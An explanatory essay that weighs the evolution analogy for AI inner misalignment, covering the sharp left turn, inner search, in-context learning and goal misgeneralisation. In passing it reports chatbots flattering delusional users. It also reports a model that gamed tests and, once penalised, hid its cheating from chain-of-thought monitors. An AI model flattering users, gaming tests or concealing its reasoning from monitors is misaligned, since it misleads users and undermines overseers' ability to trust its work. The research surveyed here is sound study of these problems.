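Alignment researchers argue about contraception mainly because of what it might imply for AI. If natural selection, which favours genes that spread, produced people who use contraception, then training an AI system to be helpful might produce one that pursues a different goal. Critics reply that training differs from natural selection in the ways that matter most.

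Much of the argument concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots. Developers first train a network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. They then train it on conversations and problems, rewarding responses that people or automatic checks score highly. In both stages, gradient descent adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.

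### From squirrels to chatbots

Yudkowsky and Soares give the fullest recent version of the comparison in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. In the supplement's *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they give the example of a squirrel that hoards nuts. Squirrels had to survive the winter long before any of them could understand it, so they evolved an urge to hide nuts instead of a plan for spreading their genes.

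Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to work similarly. Many drives could produce good behaviour in training, and gradient descent tends to build whichever is easiest to reach, which may not be the one the developers intended. The difference shows once the system is more capable and has new options, just as the taste for sugar became harmful once sugar was cheap.

Their example from AI is flattery. "Do what helps the user" and "do what makes the user approve" fit the training data about equally well, but they lead to different answers when a user has delusions. Chatbots have flattered such users. This is a real case of a proxy, but it is fairly mild because developers had rewarded answers that users liked. It does not show that a network will acquire goals unrelated to its rewards.

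Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns. Selecting genomes is like tuning a program that trains networks, so it is no surprise that the resulting brains are hard to predict. Gradient descent instead adjusts the network itself, as learning adjusts the connections in a brain. Barnett et al. therefore expect developers to get roughly what they train for, much as a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too. But such a child probably also has an innate concern for what others think, which a network lacks when training begins.

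Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the two processes differ, but draw the opposite lesson. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they point out that the genome is too small to hold a complete guide to lying, so the simplest way to make our ancestors look like good friends was to make some of them good friends. Gradient descent can store vast numbers of conversational patterns, so a network can imitate friendliness without being friendly, just as one can predict what drunk people will say without drinking. Both sides agree that gradient descent controls behaviour more finely than selection does, but they disagree about whether this also gives developers control over motives.

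*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares developers to dog breeders, who choose both the environment and the traits they reward. Dogs have turned out fairly friendly to people, and gradient descent should do better because it doesn't have to wait for useful mutations. Networks can also represent concepts such as human welfare, which no dog's genome encodes, although a network could represent human welfare without caring about it.

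Breeding can also go wrong. *The Standard Analogy* is a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI. The pessimist gives the example of farmers who bred from the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop and got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. The optimist answers that careful breeders could have foreseen this, and that training gives far more guidance than selection because developers can specify billions of expected outputs. The pessimist's main argument is that human evolution is our only example of an outer process producing general intelligence. That is a reason to study it, but a single case is a weak basis for prediction when the details matter so much.

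### Who designs the learner

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, argues that the comparison overlooks the engineers' role. He defines the evolutionary picture of AI development by three features: people run an automated search that finds an inner algorithm, the search does most of the design work, and the inner algorithm is intelligent on its own once the search ends. He doubts that AI with general human abilities will be developed in a way that has all three features.

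In his alternative, the genome corresponds to the code engineers write, learning within a lifetime corresponds to training, and an adult's thoughts and actions correspond to what the trained network does. Evolution has no place in this picture because the engineers do what evolution did.

His main reason is the amount of computation that automated search would need. Automated search is good at finding algorithms that take little computation to run but are too complicated for people to write, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, may need weeks on a supercomputer, so trying out millions of them is hardly practical, but they rest on simple principles that people can work out. Similarly, engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied birds and aerodynamics rather than breeding generations of machines.

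Byrnes's objection is about how people will build AI, and he does not offer it as reassurance. Under either picture, he expects very difficult problems with a system's inner goals, and he says he has no idea which would be safer. If he is right, the best precedent for a misaligned AI is a boy who keeps playing chess after the praise has stopped, rather than a couple who use contraception.

Byrnes also mentioned GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as a possible exception, because it could in a sense learn from the text it was reading, and gradient descent had produced that ability. He did not think this kind of learning would be enough for general intelligence. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* proposes a rival comparison, in which gradient descent corresponds to evolution and this learning from context to human learning. *The Darwinian Mind of the Machine* (van Oostendorp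 and D'Alessandro, 2026) likewise describes training as a very fast form of evolution, drawing on the linguists' argument that children hear too little language to learn its grammar without innate help.

Gradient descent changes a network's weights much as experience changes a brain's connections, which supports Byrnes's comparison. But what a model learns from a conversation usually disappears when the conversation ends, as an animal's learning disappears when it dies, which supports Buckman's. To choose between the two comparisons for questions about alignment, we would need to know at which level a system's goals form.

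### Billions of steps, then deletion

In 2022 Soares predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas while the methods that had kept it aligned stop working. Soares based this partly on human history, in which technology advanced rapidly although brains had hardly changed. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope (2023) argues that technology advanced this way for a reason that does not apply to AI.

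The reason is culture, which lets people pass on some of what they learn, whereas most of what other animals learn is lost when they die. To estimate how much difference this made, Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or 631 million seconds. One person then makes about 1.26 billion updates in the time selection takes to make one. If only one ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches later generations, culture still transmits about 126,000 updates for each one that selection makes, which Pope rounds to 100,000.

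The result depends heavily on the share that people pass on:

| Share passed on | Culture's speed relative to selection |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 126,000 times |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,260 times |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1.3 times |

The calculation also counts one brain update as equivalent to one generation of selection. Pope thinks a brain update probably counts for more, but nobody has measured the effect of either. The estimate is best read as an argument that culture could easily be much faster than selection, which few people would dispute.

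Pope adds that AI developers spend most of their computing power on one large training run, rather than training millions of networks, deleting them and then making one small change to the training program. Even a well-known two-level training method used only 10 to 40 times as much computation in its inner loop as in its outer one, and later researchers got about the same results with almost no inner loop. AI development therefore has no billionfold surplus of wasted learning that could be put to use.

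Pope makes a similar argument about contraception. Each person's brain learns afresh, so he sees modern people and their ancestors as more like two separate training runs on different data. Alignment researchers often describe people instead as a system that evolution trained in one environment and deployed in another. On Pope's view, it is unsurprising that modern people and their ancestors want different things, and this is weak evidence of how one trained network will behave in a new situation.

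Quintin Pope argued that developers would repeat evolution's mistake only if they deliberately created an inner optimiser, gave it billions of times more optimising power than the outer one, and let it run unsupervised. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Zvi Mowshowitz answers that an inner optimiser is no safer if it arises by accident, and that it only has to be better than the outer process at what matters. Groups that discouraged having children, such as monastic orders, stayed small, so selection did limit human culture, but not enough to keep it aligned with reproduction.

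He is also not reassured by the argument about separate training runs. Developers keep changing the data and the methods, so if the outcome depends on the details of each run, they face that risk again with every new model.

His broadest complaint is that Pope dismisses the evidence completely. He argues that we would be more optimistic about AI if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and people had consciously pursued genetic fitness, so what actually happened should make us less optimistic. Pope replied that the jump in human capabilities is evidence of a general tendency only if it would have been unlikely without that tendency, and that culture made it almost certain anyway.

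Suppose we think there is a 50 per cent chance that optimisers in general tend to produce such jumps, and that the human jump was certain if they do. Seeing the jump then raises our estimate to only 53 per cent if culture had a 90 per cent chance of producing it anyway, and to 67 per cent if culture had a 50 per cent chance. Mowshowitz is therefore right that Pope's "no evidence" is too strong, but the evidence is weak for anyone who finds the cultural explanation convincing.

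That explanation may be wrong. Many animals pass on learned behaviour through imitation, so humans were not the first species whose learning could survive an individual's death. Something else, perhaps language, must have made passing on learned behaviour so much more productive in humans.

Byrnes raised a different problem in a comment on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, another posting of Pope's essay. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, although they received no new data. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, also kept improving for as long as it trained. The language models of the time could not do anything comparable, so a jump might come when developers added this ability.

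Byrnes returned to the subject in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), where he imagines a designer who sets up the first humans and then leaves them alone for 100,000 years. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* uses this story to reconcile his view with Pope's. It suggests that the important factor is how closely anyone supervises the learning, whether or not the learners die along the way. Asking about supervision is better than asking which parts of evolution match which parts of training, because developers can answer the question about supervision for a particular system.

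An exchange in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026) suggests how AI could acquire something like culture. A million copies of a model could each gather a week of experience, and developers could use that experience to train its successor. If this worked, each new model would start with what the previous one had learned, as children start with their parents' knowledge. The more of the training material developers checked, the more closely they would supervise this process.

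### Whether gradient descent favours inner search

The comparison with evolution is closer if training produces networks that search among options. Hubinger and colleagues expect pressure for compact solutions to favour such networks. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) responds that a short program can require an enormous amount of computing. For example, one of the shortest sorting programs shuffles a list until it is in order, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten items.

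A network has a fixed amount of computation for each output. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to get the best results within that limit, with little pressure to keep the network's description short. Any computation the network uses to compare options is unavailable for a better set of ready-made responses. The instructions for building a brain, by contrast, had to fit into a small genome, so evolution may have favoured search much more strongly.

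The essay allows that gradient descent might still produce controllers, which pursue a target without comparing options, and that it might produce search in tasks such as random mazes, where no shortcut works.

In the comments, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that the essay's idea of search was too narrow. People solving hard problems rarely list possible actions and score each one. They break the problem into parts and use analogies. Wentworth counts any such general method as search, while the essay's author would call it "not very search-like". The argument about how much computation search requires is strong against listing and scoring many options, but much weaker against the efficient general methods that Wentworth expects capable networks to learn.

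Another argument compares how often neurons fire and network units compute before the outer process evaluates the result. A cortical neuron that fires about once every six and a half seconds will fire about 240 million times in 50 years. In ordinary language-model training, a network unit computes once for each token, and the training program scores every prediction. Natural selection might therefore favour general methods more strongly than gradient descent does, because an inherited change has to be useful across a whole life, while gradient descent can produce tricks for single examples.

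However, training programs average their corrections over many examples, so tricks that help with only one example tend to cancel out. Frequent use is also not enough to make something general. A heart muscle cell contracts about 1.8 billion times in 50 years but always does the same thing. The comparison matters only if the tasks are also varied.

Experiments have shown that gradient descent can produce search, which answers the simplest part of the question. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues examined a network that had learned Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. Its designers had not programmed it to plan. They found internal patterns that represented the routes it was going to push boxes along, and altering these patterns changed its moves accordingly. The network seemed to extend possible routes from the boxes and the targets at once, and it solved more puzzles when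 it had extra time before moving.

This is strong evidence of an inner optimiser, but the conditions favoured one. The puzzles vary and allow few shortcuts, and the network's design lets it repeat a calculation several times before each move. Evidence from language models is more limited. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, it represented possible rhymes before starting the second line. When they suppressed the representation of "rabbit", it wrote a different line ending in "habit". The model was planning ahead, but its search covered only a few rhymes.

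### Learners inside trained networks

A network can also contain a learner but no planner. Given a few words and their translations into an invented language, a language model may translate the next word correctly without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

In 2022 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed how a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, could do this by gradient descent. Suppose the context contains pairs of numbers, *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ, and the task is to predict *y* for a new *x*. A learner that fits the rule *y* = *wx*, starting from *w* = 0 and taking one step of size *η* down the slope of the squared error, predicts:

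*y* = *η* Σ*y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ*x*

A simplified attention layer, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to each other, can calculate the same sum. It multiplies the new *x* by each earlier *x*ᵢ and uses the result to weight *y*ᵢ. If the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), *η* is 0.2 and the new *x* is 3, the prediction is 0.2 × (6 + 24) = 6, which fits the rule *y* = 2*x*. Small networks that von Oswald's group trained on such tasks ended up doing nearly the same calculation.

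These networks contain an inner learner. They have an inner objective only in the as-if sense, because the layer acts as though it were reducing an error but never calculates that error. Larger models may work differently. In 2023 Lingfeng Shen and colleagues found that, in a real language model, the order of the examples affected in-context learning differently from how it affected gradient descent on the same examples.

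Benoit Dherin and colleagues at Google gave a more general description in 2025. Let *a* be the list of numbers that attention passes to the next layer without the context, and let *a* + *d* be the list with it. If the next layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, *W*, then:

*W*(*a* + *d*) = (*W* + *Wda*ᵀ/|*a*|²)*a*

The right-hand side is what the layer would do without the context if its weights had changed slightly, so reading the context has the same effect as a temporary change of weights. But the equation is true for any *d*, including one that makes the answer worse, so by itself it doesn't show that there is an inner learner or an inner objective.

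Other researchers have used an outer process to find a new learning rule, which is closer to what evolution did. In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind let a population of programs learn many games while an outer loop adjusted their learning rule. The rule it found beat the best human-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games, and also did well on games the outer loop had not used. This weakens Byrnes' argument from history, because an automated search has now found a leading learning algorithm. The work still fits his picture in that people designed the framework and the search filled in the rule. The result is an inner learner, but its rewards came from the games, so it does not show that a new objective arose inside it.

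*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) combines slow and fast learning in a language model. The slow part is reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, and the fast part is revising written instructions in the model's context. A second model criticises what the first one did and suggests changes to the instructions, and the program keeps versions that do well on different problems. The program revises the instructions again after every six weight updates.

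The combined method matched the best result of ordinary reinforcement learning in a third as many steps on two of three tasks, predicting the output of computer code and checking facts. On the third, mathematics, it needed about 30 per cent fewer steps. It also left the model better able to learn something new. In one run, the researchers trained models on fact-checking for 200 steps and then switched to code. Over the next 200 steps, ordinary training raised accuracy on code from 18.5 per cent to at most 21.1 per cent, while the combined method reached 39.8 per cent.

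These are good results for two-speed learning, but they don't show a new inner learner or an inner objective. A separate program revises the instructions, using the same reward as the slow part. The arrangement also reverses the biological one, because the fast part works by variation and selection while the slow part uses gradient descent. Unlike what an animal learns, the instructions remain as text that people can read and other models can use.

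The clearest evidence for a changed goal comes from a simpler experiment that Lauro Langosco and colleagues published in 2022. They trained a program on a video game where the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. It still avoided obstacles well, but it pursued a proxy for the coin. This is the failure that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, although the program may have been running right out of habit, without representing any goal. Varying the coin's position during training made the failure much less common, which supports those who think developers can predict and correct such proxies.

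### Long chains of reasoning

Since 2024, developers have trained language models to write long chains of reasoning before answering. A model tries a problem many times, a checker scores the final answers, and reinforcement learning makes the chains that led to good answers more likely. This resembles evolution more than ordinary training does, because one score covers a long inner process.

Chain-of-thought reasoning also removes one obstacle to inner search, the limit on how many steps a model can perform in sequence. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 126 layers, performs at most about 500 sequential steps per token. A chain of 10,000 tokens allows about 5 million, because each token can build on the ones before it. A model that writes down several approaches, compares them and picks one meets the narrow definition of an optimiser for as long as the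 chain lasts.

This training still differs from evolution in important ways. A chain of 10,000 tokens is tiny compared with Pope's figure of 1.26 billion updates in a human generation. The model also starts from weights that contain much human knowledge, and training does not reset those weights after each chain. Most importantly, reinforcement learning changes the probability of each token in the chain, whereas selection cannot strengthen a particular thought in an animal's brain. In this respect, reinforcement learning is closer to learning within a lifetime.

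Developers can also read the chains, although this has limits. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model training on programming tasks had learned to make the tests pass without doing the work, and that its chains often included plans to cheat. When the researchers penalised such thoughts, the model learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. The model was searching for ways to pass the tests, so the case shows an inner optimiser pursuing something its developers did not want. But the training rewarded passing the tests. Like the farmers with the aggressive hens, the developers had selected for the wrong thing. The experiment therefore does not show a model whose goal has diverged from its reward, as people's goals have diverged from fitness.

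### What would settle it

Researchers could test the comparison by training the same kind of network in three ways. One group would learn by gradient descent, a second by selection among networks with slightly different weights, and a third by selection among short "genomes" that build networks, which then learn. All three would train on the same tasks until they scored equally well, and then face new situations in which the intended goal and its proxies lead to different choices. If only the third group pursued proxies, Barnett and colleagues would be right that the indirect route through a genome causes the problem. If all three did so equally often, the differences between selection and gradient descent would matter much less than critics think.

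A forecasting contest could test whether proxies are as unpredictable as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. Outside teams would see a model's training data and rewards and predict what it will pursue when it gets new tools or abilities. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the worst surprises to come late, so the forecasts would count against their view only if they stayed accurate as models became more capable.

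To find an inner objective, researchers would have to locate whatever represents the network's target and change it. A network that really searches should then plan just as skilfully towards the new target, even in unfamiliar situations. If the network's behaviour becomes confused instead, its skill probably consists of routines that training built around the old target.
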